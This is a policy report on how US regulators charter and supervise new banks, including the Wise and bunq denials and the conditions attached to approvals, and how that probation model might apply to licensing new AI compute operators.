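# Bank charter review and probation as a model for screening new AI compute operators

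## How a new bank gets permission to open, and why compute operators are compared with it

A bank charter is the legal permission to exist and operate as a bank. In the United States, a group founding a bank must get one before the bank opens. Regulators review the group's business plan, capital and managers, and attach conditions to any approval. The new bank is then in effect on probation for its first few years, normally three, while regulators watch it more closely than an established bank. They call this the *de novo* period, and they call a bank *de novo* if it is newly founded rather than the result of a merger or a conversion.

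The AI boom has produced young firms whose position looks somewhat similar to that of new banks. They build large clusters of AI chips, often with borrowed money, and rent them out. Few have a long record, and many are growing very fast. If one collapses or gives the wrong people access, outsiders bear some of the damage. This raises the question of whether a probationary licence modelled on the one for banks would suit them.

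### Two permissions

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the US Treasury, charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and uses its fund to cover insured depositors when a bank fails. A national bank that plans to offer insured deposits must apply to both agencies, according to the OCC's *Comptroller's Licensing Manual* (2021). Dave, a mobile finance app, applied to both in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Dave Seeks Permission to Become a National Bank* (2026).

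States also charter banks, but a state bank that wants insured deposits needs the FDIC's approval too. For example, the consumer lender OneMain needed approval from both Utah's financial regulator and the FDIC for its new bank (PYMNTS, *OneMain Financial Gets FDIC Approval to Launch a Bank*, 2026). A company that owns a bank may need the Federal Reserve's approval as well.

Some banks need only the charter. A national trust bank looks after other people's assets as a trustee or custodian. It generally takes no deposits and isn't legally required to carry FDIC insurance, though the OCC notes that some trust banks have it. The crypto company Ripple received final approval for a national trust bank in October 2026. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Ripple wins final OCC approval for national trust bank* (2026), the bank will manage the reserves behind Ripple's dollar-pegged token but won't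 take deposits or make loans, and the token's holders will have no government guarantee.

The Independent Community Bankers of America, a trade association of small banks, objects to this lighter charter and has sued the OCC over a 2026 rule on what trust banks may do besides trust business. According to CryptoPotato's *Coinbase Joins Ripple as OCC Gives Green Light to Trust Bank Charter* (2026), the association argues that Congress never meant the trust charter to give crypto firms the credibility of a federal licence without deposit insurance, community lending duties and the stricter capital rules. A legal overview on Mondaq, however, describes the rule as a clarification that neither expands nor contracts the OCC's powers. Tiered licences would lead to similar disputes in any industry, because firms will prefer the lighter tier and someone has to decide which ones qualify for it.

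### From the first meeting to the third year

The organisers of a national bank meet OCC staff before they file anything, then submit an application and publish a notice so that the public can comment. Examiners interview the organisers and check whether their projections are realistic. The OCC aims to decide within 120 days of receiving a complete application. If the decision is favourable, the OCC grants preliminary conditional approval, which allows the group to hire staff, raise capital, write its policies and test its computer systems, but not to do any banking. The group has 12 months to raise the capital and 18 months to open. Shortly before the planned opening, examiners visit for a pre-opening examination to see whether the bank is ready. If they are satisfied, the OCC grants final approval, the bank opens, and the de novo period starts. This lasts as long as the OCC thinks necessary,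 generally at least three years.

The approval is split in two mostly because organising a bank is expensive. The first decision gives the founders some assurance before they spend most of the money, though the OCC can change or withdraw the approval if the facts it relied on change before the bank opens.

The FDIC adopted a similar split in August 2026. Under its *Revised Procedures for Processing Federal Deposit Insurance Applications* (2026), an applicant that meets the requirements gets a contingent authorization within 120 days and an approval within the following 12 months, and the agency checks before opening that the bank has met every condition. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) compared this timetable with the OCC's. Both agencies now give a bank 18 months to open after the first-stage decision, so a group that files with both at once could take about 22 months from application to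 opening and still be on time. But the agencies are not required to decide together. Davis Polk also notes that the FDIC has not said what happens to an applicant that falls short of the standard at day 120. By contrast, the OCC's written procedure, *Filing Decision Process* (2026), allows it to approve, approve on conditions, deny, or return a filing as materially deficient. If the FDIC can leave a weak application pending, its 120-day target applies in practice mainly to applicants that meet the standard.

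Recent cases show how long approval takes. Ripple applied in July 2025 and received conditional approval that December and final approval about ten months later. Coinbase, the crypto exchange, received conditional approval in April 2026 and final approval on 6 November (The Paypers, *Coinbase gets OCC approval for national trust charter*, 2026). Coinbase says it spent the months in between building compliance systems and hiring the required staff, which is the purpose of the organisation phase. Both are trust banks, so neither had to wait for the FDIC.

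The Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 6955* (2026) reports that around 130 new US banks opened each year from 2000 to 2009, but only around six a year have opened since 2010. It says that some people blame the cost of complying with regulation, and that industry consolidation and the spread of alternative financial products may also have played a part by weakening demand for new banks. Any study of how young banks fare therefore has to rely heavily on banks founded before 2010.

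The current leaders of both agencies want more new charters. The OCC (2026) counted 40 applications for new charters in the 18 months to August 2026. PYMNTS compares that with 48 from 2011 through 2024, which makes the recent annual rate nearly eight times the earlier one. By November the agency had approved 28 applications in two years, according to Newsroom America's *OCC's Gould Vows to 'Double Down' on Deregulation* (2026). However, these totals include trust banks, and as of August only one new full-service national bank had opened, the first in five years.

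### The leverage ratio

One number comes up constantly in decisions on new banks. The Tier 1 leverage ratio is a bank's core capital (roughly, the owners' money) divided by its average total assets. Take a small invented bank, and ignore the averaging:

| What the bank owns | $ million | Where the money came from | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and government bonds | 30 | Deposits | 92 |
| Loans | 70 | Owners' capital | 8 |
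| **Total** | **100** | **Total** | **100** |

A bank with $8 million in capital and $100 million in assets has a capital ratio of 8 percent. If $5 million of its loans become worthless, it still owes its depositors $92 million, so the owners absorb the loss. Capital falls to $3 million, assets fall to $95 million, and the ratio drops to about 3.2 percent. If the bad loans come to $10 million instead, the owners' money is gone and the bank is $2 million short of what it owes. The FDIC covers the shortfall for insured deposits.

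The ratio also limits growth. If the bank takes in another $100 million of deposits and lends it all out without a single bad loan, its assets double, its capital stays at $8 million and its ratio drops to 4 percent. To grow that much and stay at 8 percent, it needs another $8 million from its owners or from profits.

The FDIC's standard minimum for new banks has long been capital equal to 8 percent of assets. Its policy, as described in FDIC (1997), required a new bank to start with enough capital to stay at or above that ratio throughout its first three years. Founders who plan to reach $200 million in assets by year three therefore have to raise about $16 million at the start, plus enough to cover the bank's losses before it turns a profit. The FDIC can require more, and it set a minimum of 15 percent for OneMain's bank. Title I of H.R. 6955, which a House committee approved in March 2026,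 would instead let new banks phase in their capital requirements over three years.

A ratio like this only works when the risk is on the balance sheet. A trust bank may have few assets of its own while looking after billions that belong to clients, which the ratio doesn't count. The OCC therefore usually asks a trust bank for more capital than the standard ratios imply, and sets the amount case by case. Mondaq gives recent starting requirements of $7 million and $10 million, and a separate requirement to hold enough liquid assets to cover at least 180 days of operating expenses. The same problem would arise with compute firms, because much of what could go wrong in a cluster is unrelated to the size of its owner's assets.

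### Compute operators and neoclouds

A compute operator is a firm that runs a large cluster of AI chips, meaning thousands of specialised processors wired together so they can work on one job. Some operators use the cluster themselves, as an AI developer does when it trains models in its own data centre. Others rent it out.

A neocloud is a young cloud company, such as CoreWeave or Nebius, whose main business is renting out AI chips. Every neocloud is a compute operator, but many compute operators are not neoclouds, including the biggest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Those three sell general computing, storage and software to a wide range of customers, and they can use large profits from older businesses to help pay for construction. A neocloud typically sells one main product, depends on fewer customers, and relies more on outside money to buy its chips. It also has a shorter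 track record for lenders, customers and regulators to examine.

That last feature is why neoclouds are compared with new banks. A regulator would have to judge a neocloud in its first year on roughly what the OCC has when it reviews a proposed bank: its plan, its money, and the past careers of the people in charge. The comparison is much weaker for Amazon or Microsoft because they are established companies, though they may well pose larger risks.

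### Two kinds of harm

"Failure" can mean two quite different things for a compute operator, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

A compute operator can fail financially or fail at security. In a financial collapse, the operator cannot pay its debts, its lenders lose money, and customers who depended on its cluster may lose access at short notice. Banks get into the same kind of trouble. In a security failure, a customer might use rented chips to run cyberattacks or build a dangerous AI system, or an intruder might steal computing time or the files that make up a client's AI model. Either kind of failure can happen without the other, so a highly profitable operator may still have security failures.

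The bank chartering process developed mainly to address financial risk. The OCC considers, among other things, whether a proposed bank has enough capital for its plan, whether it can reasonably expect to become and stay profitable, and whether it poses an acceptable risk to the deposit insurance fund. Its reviews of a new bank also focus on financial risk and include checks, at least quarterly, of performance against the business plan.

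Bank regulation also addresses misuse. Banks have to identify their customers, run a programme against money laundering, and report suspicious transactions, in many cases from $5,000 upwards. The OCC reviews that programme in every supervisory cycle. It also takes fingerprints from proposed directors and executives. A new trust bank must submit its information security programme and obtain an independent review of its security measures before it can open. These rules are the part of the bank model closest to the security problem in compute. They work quite differently from the capital rules, because capital, the owners' money, pays for losses after they have happened. Requiring more of it would not keep money launderers out of a bank or hackers out of a cluster.

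Probation may also work less well for judging security. A bank's loans and deposits appear in its accounts, so a year of steady profits gives examiners some evidence that it is sound. A cluster operator with no known thefts after three years may have excellent defences, but it may also be that no capable attacker has tried yet, or that a theft went unnoticed. Time without an incident is therefore weaker evidence for a cluster operator, and a regulator would need to test the defences directly.

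Compute also has no obvious counterpart to deposit insurance. No public fund protects a neocloud's customers, so no agency like the FDIC has its own money at stake and its own reason to reject an applicant. If a compute licence resembles anything in banking, it is probably the single permission a trust bank needs more than the two an ordinary bank needs.

As of late 2026, no jurisdiction appears to license compute operators, meaning that none requires a firm to show it is fit to run an AI cluster before it may do so. This finding is provisional, because it is hard to rule out such a licence in every country. Operators do need other permissions, such as planning consent, a grid connection and, for some chips that cross borders, an export licence. These mostly concern a building, a power supply or a shipment of hardware. A firm could obtain all of them without any official asking whether its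 business plan made sense or whether its managers had ever secured a data centre.

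## What an applicant must show: business plan, capital and management

A proposed bank has no accounts to audit and no past customers to ask. According to the FDIC's *Deposit Insurance Applications Procedures Manual* (2019), its success will therefore depend largely on its managers and directors, its capital and the soundness of its business plan. Most of what the two agencies ask of applicants relates to one of these.

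### The legal standards

The OCC's chartering rule is section 5.20 of Title 12 of the federal regulations, which appears online as the eCFR's *Organizing a national bank or Federal savings association*. When the OCC evaluates an application, it considers whether the proposed bank:

- has organisers who know banking law
- has competent managers and directors, with experience relevant to the services it will provide
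- has enough capital for the volume and type of business it projects
- has a reasonable prospect of becoming and staying profitable
- will operate in a safe and sound manner
- has a name that doesn't misrepresent what it is or what it offers

Four broader aims guide the decision: a sound banking system, fair access to financial services, compliance with the law, and fair treatment of customers.

Section 1816 of Title 12 of the U.S. Code requires the FDIC to consider seven factors: the bank's financial history and condition, the adequacy of its capital, its earnings prospects, the character and fitness of its managers, the risk it poses to the deposit insurance fund, the convenience and needs of the community it will serve, and whether its corporate powers fit the purposes of deposit insurance law. The OCC may also consider these factors.

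Neither list contains numbers or weights. The OCC may let strength in one area make up for weakness in another, though a serious flaw such as an unrealistic earnings forecast can be enough for it to deny an application. It evaluates the plan and the people together, so it treats a poor plan as evidence against the group that wrote it and generally denies the application. It expects more from applicants in weak local economies and highly competitive markets. At the FDIC, staff with delegated authority can act on an application only if they have resolved all seven factors in its favour, so a doubtful case has to go higher up the agency.

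These standards are broad and give officials a lot of room in applying them. That helps when a business is new and nobody has written detailed rules for it, but applicants can't work out from the text alone how much capital or experience will be enough.

### The business plan

The business plan covers the bank's first three years. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, reproduces the FDIC's current list of what the plan must contain. Applicants describe their market and competitors, their expected customers, the products they will sell and any branches they will open. They supply financial projections by quarter and explain the assumptions behind them. They also include sensitivity analyses or stress tests, which recalculate the projections under worse conditions, such as higher loan losses. The FDIC also asks for a chart of who owns the bank, a list of the work it will do itself or outsource,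 and details of any contract between the bank and its parent company or insiders.

Examiners can check whether the parts of a three-year forecast fit together, even though they can't know whether it will come true. The OCC reviews the projected balance sheets and income statements to see if the assumptions are reasonable and consistent with the rest of the plan. For example, a bank that expects to sign up 50,000 credit card customers in its first year needs a marketing budget large enough to find them. In its 2019 manual, the FDIC tells the staff member in charge of an application to ask whether the major parts of the proposal make clear business sense and whether the organisers have identified and dealt with the main risks.

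Both agencies also want operational detail. The OCC warned in its June 2026 bulletin, *Filing Decision Process*, that it may return an application if the organisers have not defined each product precisely and explained how they will run it and manage its risks. In *Bank Charter Update*, Chorazak, Freas and colleagues (2026) advise applicants to document how the bank will operate as well as what it intends to do. They add that an unusual business model may need more supporting detail, since regulators have fewer similar banks to compare it with.

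In their plan, the organisers of a full-service bank must also assess what local consumers, businesses, non-profits and governments need from a bank, and explain how they will meet the goals of the Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages banks to lend throughout the areas they serve. The OCC might not apply this requirement to special-purpose banks.

The public sees only part of the plan. For instance, Wise's *Application to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) came with a request to keep its financial projections confidential. People who comment on an application may therefore not see the figures that matter most.

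### Capital

Under the OCC's rule, a new bank must have enough initial capital for its projected business after subtracting the cost of organising it. The founders in the earlier example, who planned to reach $200 million in assets by year three, needed $16 million to meet the FDIC's minimum. The invented figures below show what they have to raise once organising costs and early losses are added:

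| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| 8 percent of $200 million in assets | 16 |
| Costs of organising the bank | 2 |
| Net losses over the first three years | 3 |
| **Capital to raise** | **21** |

The third item depends on a forecast. Suppose the founders assumed that the bank would lose 1 percent a year on loans averaging $100 million. If the real figure is 3 percent, the bank loses another $2 million a year, or $6 million over three years. It ends year three with $10 million in capital instead of $16 million, and its ratio is about 5 percent. Founders who forecast too few bad loans will raise too little capital even if their arithmetic is correct, so examiners compare the loss forecast with results at similar banks.

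Examiners also check whether the applicant can get the money. An applicant tells the FDIC how much it plans to raise, how, and which investors have already committed, and it provides the final list of shareholders later. If a company sponsors the bank, the OCC expects that company to be able to support the bank and find more capital when needed. Without a sponsor, extra money often has to come from the directors, so the OCC prefers a board that could supply it or has a realistic plan for getting it.

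The eCFR text also includes rules about incentives. Directors don't have to be wealthy, but the stock they buy should be a real commitment relative to what they own. They shouldn't need the bank's dividends or fees to pay their own debts, presumably because they would then have a reason to take money out of the bank when it ought to stay in. The bank may not pay anyone a fee that depends on the OCC's decision. If the OCC denies the application, the organisers bear the organising costs.

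### Directors and officers

The organising group must have at least five members, and many or all of them usually join the first board. Every organiser, director, executive officer and holder of 10 percent or more of the voting stock files an Interagency Biographical and Financial Report, a standard form covering their career and finances. The FDIC begins background checks within 30 days of receiving an application but may not finish them until after its first-stage decision.

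Regulators then interview the organisers. The OCC expects each organiser to know the business plan, and an interview is a good way to check whether they do, since founders can pay consultants to write a convincing document. An OCC field investigation can also include discussions with current and prospective employees, potential vendors, and others who would have direct responsibilities at the bank, according to Katten, a law firm that analysed the Wise decision.

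The rule calls for experience relevant to the services the bank will provide, so general business success isn't enough. Someone who has run a wealth management office, for example, may not be qualified to run a credit card lender. If the organisers have limited banking experience, the senior executives must make up for it. The FDIC wants the proposed chief executive's name in the initial application but will accept the other names later. The OCC counts early hiring in an applicant's favour, because an executive who joins early can help write the plan.

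When an existing holding company sponsors the bank, the OCC looks mainly at the sponsor's resources and record, and less at the individual organisers. This gives the OCC some history to examine even though the bank is new. The sponsor's past can also count against the application, as it did for Wise.

Before the bank opens, the group may not hire an officer or appoint a director if the OCC objects. The OCC keeps that veto for two years after the bank opens, or longer if it sees a need.

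### The FDIC's timetable since August 2026

The FDIC's new procedure applies to applications that it received after 15 August 2026. It has these steps:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 business days after receipt | The FDIC acknowledges the application. |
| Day 30 | Staff review it for completeness, request missing information and begin background checks. |
| Day 90 | Staff interview the organisers, together with the chartering agency where possible. |
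| Day 120 | The FDIC issues a contingent authorization, if warranted, and lists the conditions for opening. |
| 12 months after the authorization | The FDIC reviews the remaining documents and makes its final decision. |
| 6 months after final approval | Examiners visit 30 days before the planned opening, and the bank receives its insurance certificate. |

The FDIC encourages organisers to meet with it before filing and assigns them a case manager at that meeting as their main contact, according to Banking Dive. Morrison Foerster's *FDIC Announces New Deposit Insurance Application Process* (2026) notes that the agency has also kept a 2018 option under which it comments on a draft application within 60 days.

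By day 120 the FDIC has seen the business plan, the projections and the proposed capital raise. Over the following year it receives many of the documents that would show whether the bank can function, including the final contracts with technology suppliers, the final risk and compliance policies, the employment agreements and the results of the capital raise. A contingent authorization therefore means that the FDIC found the proposal acceptable on the evidence it had, and Davis Polk stresses that the authorization doesn't guarantee final approval.

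The new target of 120 days is not much shorter than the four months the FDIC already aimed for in 2019. The four months ran from the day an application was substantially complete, which can take several rounds of questions. The 120 days are now counted from receipt, but the decision at the end is only provisional. Erebor and Augustus, two recent banks that applied before the change, waited about five months and seven and a half months from receipt, and Davis Wright Tremaine considers both impressively fast. The firm thinks a minimum of 18 months may still be a reasonable estimate for many applicants until there is evidence of faster decisions.

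The new procedure doesn't cover applicants that miss the standard at day 120, but the 2019 manual covers some of them. Under that manual, staff were to return a wholly inadequate application promptly, and to return one that was still incomplete after the applicant had answered a request for information. If staff still do this, incomplete applications will leave the queue, but a complete application with an unconvincing plan could stay in it.

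A 2024 resolution required FDIC staff to brief the board on any application outstanding for more than nine months. Such briefings would at least bring a stalled application to the board's attention, but Davis Polk points out that the FDIC hasn't said whether the resolution still applies. It also notes that the new process can take 16 months from application to final approval, so if the resolution still applies, the agency will have to decide whether the nine months run from the application or from the contingent authorization.

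### The OCC's policy on returns and denials

Under its June 2026 bulletin, the OCC will return a filing without a decision, before any meaningful processing, if essential information is missing. It may also return a filing later if the applicant answers its questions inadequately. It plans to deny a filing when it has a significant supervisory or compliance concern, when approval would conflict with law or OCC policy, or when the applicant fails to provide requested information. An applicant can file again after a denial.

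The OCC described all this as consistent with its historical practice. But it also announced plans to publish every denial, so that the industry can see how it applies its criteria. Banking lawyers noticed a change. In Katten's experience, a federal banking agency that is unlikely to approve an application typically suggests withdrawing it, which spares the company a public rejection. Bunq had withdrawn an earlier US application in 2024, according to Board Stewardship's *US Regulator OCC Rejects Bunq’s Application For National Bank Charter*. The OCC has long had the legal power to deny applications, but it now seems more willing to use that power openly.

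Publicizing a denial can lower the applicant's share price. Seay (2026), writing for S&P Global, reports that on the day the Wise denial became public, the company's US-listed shares fell by about 6 percent and its London-listed shares by as much as 11 percent during trading. The threat of such a drop might encourage better applications, but it might also discourage some capable firms from applying, especially those with listed shares.

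### Wise

Wise is an international payments company based in London. Its American subsidiary, Wise US, is a licensed money transmitter in 48 states, but it relies on banks to move dollars. In June 2025 the group applied to charter a trust bank, Wise National Trust, in Austin, Texas. The new bank would have taken over most of the subsidiary's accounts and payments. Wise hoped to get the bank an account at the Federal Reserve, which would have let it settle dollar payments directly.

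On 9 July 2025, less than a month after the application, Wise US came under a consent order, a settlement in which a company agrees to correct problems that regulators have found. State regulators had found failures in how it investigated suspicious activity and in whether it reported that activity on time. They also had concerns about the data it used to monitor transactions. Wise US had not commissioned independent reviews often enough and had been slow to correct problems from earlier examinations and its own audits. It agreed to pay a $4.2 million penalty.

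The OCC denied the application on 21 July 2026, 400 days after Wise filed it. The agency wrote in *Corporate Decision #1381* (2026) that such orders are important to its decisions but don't control them. It also considered the trust bank's plan to rely heavily on the wider group's anti-money-laundering programme. Banks face stricter anti-money-laundering requirements than money transmitters do, and Wise US had a record of failing to meet even the transmitters' requirements. The OCC therefore couldn't conclude that the trust bank would comply until Wise had corrected the existing problems and built a stronger group-wide programme. It added that the trust bank would be a small part of a much larger enterprise and was meant to help that enterprise grow.

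Management was the other main problem. The OCC found that the proposed directors and managers had too little experience with controls against money laundering. They also lacked experience in fiduciary work, the trustee business at the core of a trust bank, and Wise US had never done any. The OCC held the organisers responsible for choosing people without the right background.

Prescott Ford, a former OCC examiner, told Seay he doubted that the consent order alone led to the refusal, because the OCC probably wouldn't then have needed more than a year to decide. Outsiders can't tell what happened during that time. Katten notes that the published decision doesn't show whether the OCC warned Wise about the weaknesses before refusing.

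Wise gave a somewhat different account in The Paypers' *Wise to refile US charter bid after OCC denial* (2026), saying it has since improved its investigations, customer data and staffing. It also says its original plan became unworkable partly because the Federal Reserve proposed in May 2026 to pause most approvals of accounts for uninsured trust banks. The OCC did not give that as a reason in its letter. The Paypers reports that Wise plans to submit a revised trust bank application under the GENIUS Act, the US law on stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to a currency). But Katten cites reports that Wise has dropped the trust charter and will apply for approval as a stablecoin issuer instead.

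ICBA, the trade association of small banks that has sued the OCC over trust charters, had urged the agency to reject Wise. It said afterwards that the denial was consistent with many of the concerns it had raised. ICBA has a stake in the outcome because its members might have to compete with companies like Wise.

This may be the most useful charter decision for thinking about compute. Wise was an established company that served about 19 million customers in its 2026 financial year. The OCC refused the charter because it didn't trust the company's controls against misuse or the people who would run them. It didn't list capital or profitability among its reasons. A security regulator would have to make a similar judgment about a cluster operator's controls and the people running them. However, state examiners had already inspected Wise US and recorded what they found, which gave the OCC an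 advantage that a security regulator might lack.

### bunq

The second denial, on 4 August 2026, concerned bunq, a Dutch online bank. According to Banking Dive, it had applied in January to open bunq US Bank, a full-service national bank in New York. The new bank planned to offer deposit accounts and credit cards that require no collateral. It expected to earn most of its money from monthly subscriptions and the fees that merchants' banks pay on card purchases.

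The OCC's *Corporate Decision #1384* (2026) begins its list of deficiencies with capital. The application proposed $50 million from the personal holdings of Ali Niknam, bunq's majority owner. Later information indicated the money would come from a dividend the Dutch bank would pay him. The OCC asked about this several times, in writing and in interviews, but never got a clear explanation of the capital's source or evidence that it was available. Revised projections then raised the amount to $58.3 million, with no explanation of the increase or of where the extra money would come from.

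The OCC also considered the amount of capital too small. Bunq had based its forecast of late payments on its European business, although the Dutch bank offers only secured cards, which are backed by collateral. The proposed allowance for credit losses, the sum a bank sets aside for loans it expects to go bad, was lower than at other credit card banks the OCC supervises. When bunq raised the allowance, it provided no analysis to support the new figure. The capital figure was doubtful because the loss forecast was, as in the worked example above.

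The same forecast weakened the case for profitability. The OCC found the marketing plan unrealistic because bunq had not budgeted for the likely cost of competing in a market where few people knew its name. The OCC also noted that the Dutch bank, which began commercial operations in 2015, had no full year of profit until 2023, and it attributed that profit largely to changes in European interest rates. Profits fell when rates fell in 2024 and 2025. This cast doubt on how much a bank could earn from subscriptions alone.

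The OCC found that neither the directors nor the executives had shown relevant experience with unsecured credit cards, the new bank's main form of lending. The proposed chief executive knew little about US banking law, planned to work part-time, and would spend most of the year outside the country. Some organisers had worked at banks, but in specialised areas such as wealth management and information technology.

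Because bunq's deposits would have been insured, the OCC also considered the statutory factors for deposit insurance. It reached unfavourable conclusions on four of them: capital, earnings prospects, risk to the insurance fund, and the character and fitness of management. The finding on character came from inconsistencies in what bunq's management had told the agency. This suggests that a long review can help a regulator judge an applicant, because officials can ask the same question repeatedly and see whether the answers change.

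The two letters compare as follows:

| Test | Wise | bunq |
|---|---|---|
| Business plan and profitability | Not among the stated reasons | Failed |
| Capital | Not among the stated reasons | Failed |
| Directors and managers | Failed | Failed |
| Organisers' knowledge of banking law | Failed | Failed |
| Controls against money laundering | Failed | Not among the stated reasons |

The OCC faulted bunq on five of the six considerations in its rule, all except the bank's name. A bunq spokesperson told Reuters that the OCC wanted a plan more specific to the US market, more experience with the proposed products, and more detail on the company's finances.

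Both applicants were foreign companies, but Jon Glass, a bank consultant, told Seay that foreign ownership was not a factor in either denial. It may matter more that both already had operating businesses. The OCC drew on Wise's compliance record and bunq's profit history, so neither case shows much about how the agency would treat founders who had never run a similar business.

These were still the only two denials under discussion in mid-September, when Holloway (2026) wrote *European Fintech US Bank Charter Bids Hit OCC Wall*. A third does not seem to have followed.

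### What approvals leave unexplained

The OCC must give a denied applicant its reasons in writing, but it has no such duty when it approves one. SEON's *The OCC Only Explains Itself When It Says No* criticises the resulting lack of explanation for approvals. SEON has an interest in the subject because it sells fraud-prevention software to financial companies, but its argument rests on the OCC's letters. In April 2026, for example, the OCC conditionally approved the financial technology company Mercury after finding that its proposal met "certain regulatory and policy requirements", but it did not say which ones.

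Approval letters usually explain the OCC's legal authority in much more detail than its standards for managers and business plans. In a letter on a crypto custody business, the OCC (2025) cited a 1978 act in which Congress confirmed that it may charter trust banks. This detail is useful to lawyers but gives another applicant little idea of how strong its managers or plan must be.

SEON found one exception in the 2026 approvals. The OCC conditionally approved Connectia Trust, another uninsured trust bank with a foreign parent, nineteen days before it refused Wise. Four commenters had challenged the application, and the OCC said in its response that it had made a favourable finding on profitability. Public objections may therefore be one of the few ways to get the agency to explain an approval.

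SEON also compares bunq with another foreign-controlled digital bank, which the OCC conditionally approved in January 2026. That bank must open with at least $504 million, about ten times bunq's original figure. The OCC published no analysis of how it reached the larger amount, so the two cases don't show how much capital would have been enough for bunq.

The OCC does not appear to have answered the criticism. It may keep approval letters short because a detailed letter could reveal a successful applicant's plans to its competitors. But the OCC said it published denials to show how it applies its criteria, and readers would need detailed examples of both approvals and denials to see that. An agency that licensed compute operators could publish a short finding on each test for every decision and leave out confidential figures.

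The published denials also leave out most unsuccessful applicants. Some give up after a discouraging first meeting, some withdraw, and others have their filings returned as incomplete, all without a public explanation. The 93 percent success rate implied by the agency's 28 approvals and two denials is therefore too high.

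## The conditions of approval and the first three years

When the OCC approves a new bank, it sends the founders a letter that consists largely of conditions. The founders must meet some before the bank can open and keep to others for years afterwards. The letters follow a common template, so the differences between them suggest which risks the agency took most seriously in each case.

The OCC's *Corporate Decision #1389* (2026) is a typical example. It granted preliminary conditional approval to OpenReserve, a proposed bank in Salt Lake City that plans to take deposits, make loans, hold crypto assets for customers and set up a subsidiary to issue a stablecoin. The letter has four numbered conditions, followed by twelve requirements the bank must meet before it can open.

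### What the letters require

One condition holds OpenReserve to the business plan it submitted in support of its application. Before the bank materially deviates from the plan, it must give the OCC at least 60 days' written notice and then get the agency's written consent. Material changes to its products and services count as deviations, as do changes to the plan's risk and operating limits. The OCC may attach new conditions to its consent. It has no deadline for answering, so 60 days is the minimum wait.

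The wording seems to have become stricter during 2026. The OCC's *Corporate Decision #1368* (2026), a March letter to a proposed Idaho bank called VALT, gives changes to risk and operating limits as its only example of a deviation. Letters to three other applicants in May and September add changes to products and services. VALT probably needs consent for a major new product too, since its condition covers any significant change to its operations, but OpenReserve would find it harder to argue that it doesn't need consent.

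The OCC can also withhold approval for particular activities. The OCC's *Corporate Decision #1390* (2026) approved a US bank for Revolut, a British financial technology company. The bank needs further consent before it offers currency forwards (contracts to exchange money at a fixed rate on a later date), card processing for merchants, or services to foreign banks outside its own group. It can open without these products and ask for them later, so the OCC's doubts about one product need not delay the whole bank.

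The OCC can veto new directors and senior executives at VALT for two years after it opens, and at OpenReserve and Revolut for three. It decides case by case which jobs count as senior. OpenReserve's list includes the chief information security officer, and the OCC's *Conditional Approval #1362* (2026), a letter to the Brazilian-founded digital bank Nubank, adds the executive who oversees crypto custody. A regulator of compute operators could likewise veto the person chosen to run a cluster's security.

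The capital conditions vary most. Each full-service bank must start with a minimum amount and then keep its Tier 1 leverage ratio above a set level for three years:

| Proposed bank | Minimum starting capital ($ million) | Minimum leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| VALT | 25 | 9% |
| Revolut | 95 | 10% |
| Nubank | 504 | 11% |
| OpenReserve | 210 | 12% |

All four ratios are above the FDIC's usual 8 percent. VALT has the most conventional plan and the lowest ratio. OpenReserve and Nubank will both hold some crypto assets. Revolut will offer crypto services but doesn't plan to hold crypto assets itself, and it expects the services to bring in less than 2 percent of its revenue. The ratios might therefore reflect exposure to crypto, but the OCC doesn't explain in its letters how it chose them.

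Trust banks have liquidity conditions instead of a leverage ratio. Under the OCC's *Corporate Decision #1377* (2026), a trust bank planned by Laser Digital, part of the Japanese financial group Nomura, must hold at least $6.5 million in capital. It must keep at least half of its capital, and never less than $3.25 million, in liquid assets such as cash and short-term government debt. Separately, it needs enough liquid assets to pay 180 days of operating expenses. The OCC's *Corporate Decision #1366* (2026) sets the same kinds of conditions for another crypto trust bank, National Digital Trust Company, with minimums of $15 million in capital and $7.5 million in liquid assets.

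The expenses rule can force a bank's owners to put in more than the stated capital minimum of $6.5 million. The OCC counts the expenses the bank would have while winding down in distress, so it can leave out research spending, for example. If those expenses come to $1 million a month, the bank needs about $6 million for them and at least $3.25 million for the other rule, or more than $9 million altogether. Liquid assets count only if they exceed everything the bank owes, and then only the excess counts, so the owners have to provide this money. The requirement is apparently meant to let the bank close in an orderly way and return its customers' assets. A similar reserve could keep a failing compute operator's cluster running while customers move their work elsewhere.

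### Which conditions end at opening

OpenReserve must meet most of its twelve requirements before it can open. It must hire an outside auditor, buy insurance against dishonest employees, adopt its policies and set up an information security programme. The OCC must have reviewed a full description of OpenReserve's computer systems and raised no objection. An independent reviewer must also test the online banking platform, including its protection against break-ins, and confirm in writing that the security measures are in place. This last requirement is probably the most useful for a compute licence, since a clean record is weak evidence of good security.

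Other conditions last longer:

| When the condition ends | Examples |
|---|---|
| At opening | Testing the banking platform; raising capital in the way the application described |
| Two or three years after opening | Minimum leverage ratio or liquidity; consent for deviations from the plan; consent for new directors and executives |
| No stated end | Consent for Revolut's three withheld products; limiting trust banks to trust business; complying with the new stablecoin law |

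Some of a bank's duties before opening continue in another form afterward. For instance, its security programme must meet standards that also apply to established banks, and the OCC expects an outside audit every year for at least the first three years.

### How regulators enforce the conditions

If the OCC withdraws its approval before a bank opens, the founders may lose a lot of money, but the bank has no depositors yet. Closing an operating bank does much more damage, so regulators need smaller penalties for a bank that breaks a condition of its approval.

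Those penalties come from section 1818 of Title 12 of the U.S. Code, the main statute on enforcement against banks. It lets a regulator act when a bank breaks the law, operates unsafely, or violates a written condition the regulator imposed when approving an application. The letters repeat this language to make clear that it covers their numbered conditions.

The wording makes a case easier to prove. Suppose OpenReserve's leverage ratio fell to 11 percent. The OCC might find it hard to show that the bank was unsafe, because an established bank generally counts as well capitalised at 5 percent if it also meets other ratio requirements. But the OCC would only need to show that the ratio was under 12 percent, which would violate the condition.

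A formal case starts with a notice of charges and a hearing, unless the bank agrees to an order. The order can require the bank to correct the violation and can restrict its growth. The regulator can also fine the bank for each day the violation continues and, in serious cases, remove the directors or officers responsible. In the most extreme cases, the FDIC can move to end the bank's deposit insurance.

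### The pre-opening examination and the de novo period

OpenReserve must write to the OCC at least 60 days before its planned opening to confirm that it has met the requirements and to ask for its pre-opening examination. Nubank must do so 90 days ahead. By then each bank must have finished its written policies, and examiners can check whether the staff, systems and contracts described in its application exist. But they can't judge how well the bank lends, because it hasn't made any loans.

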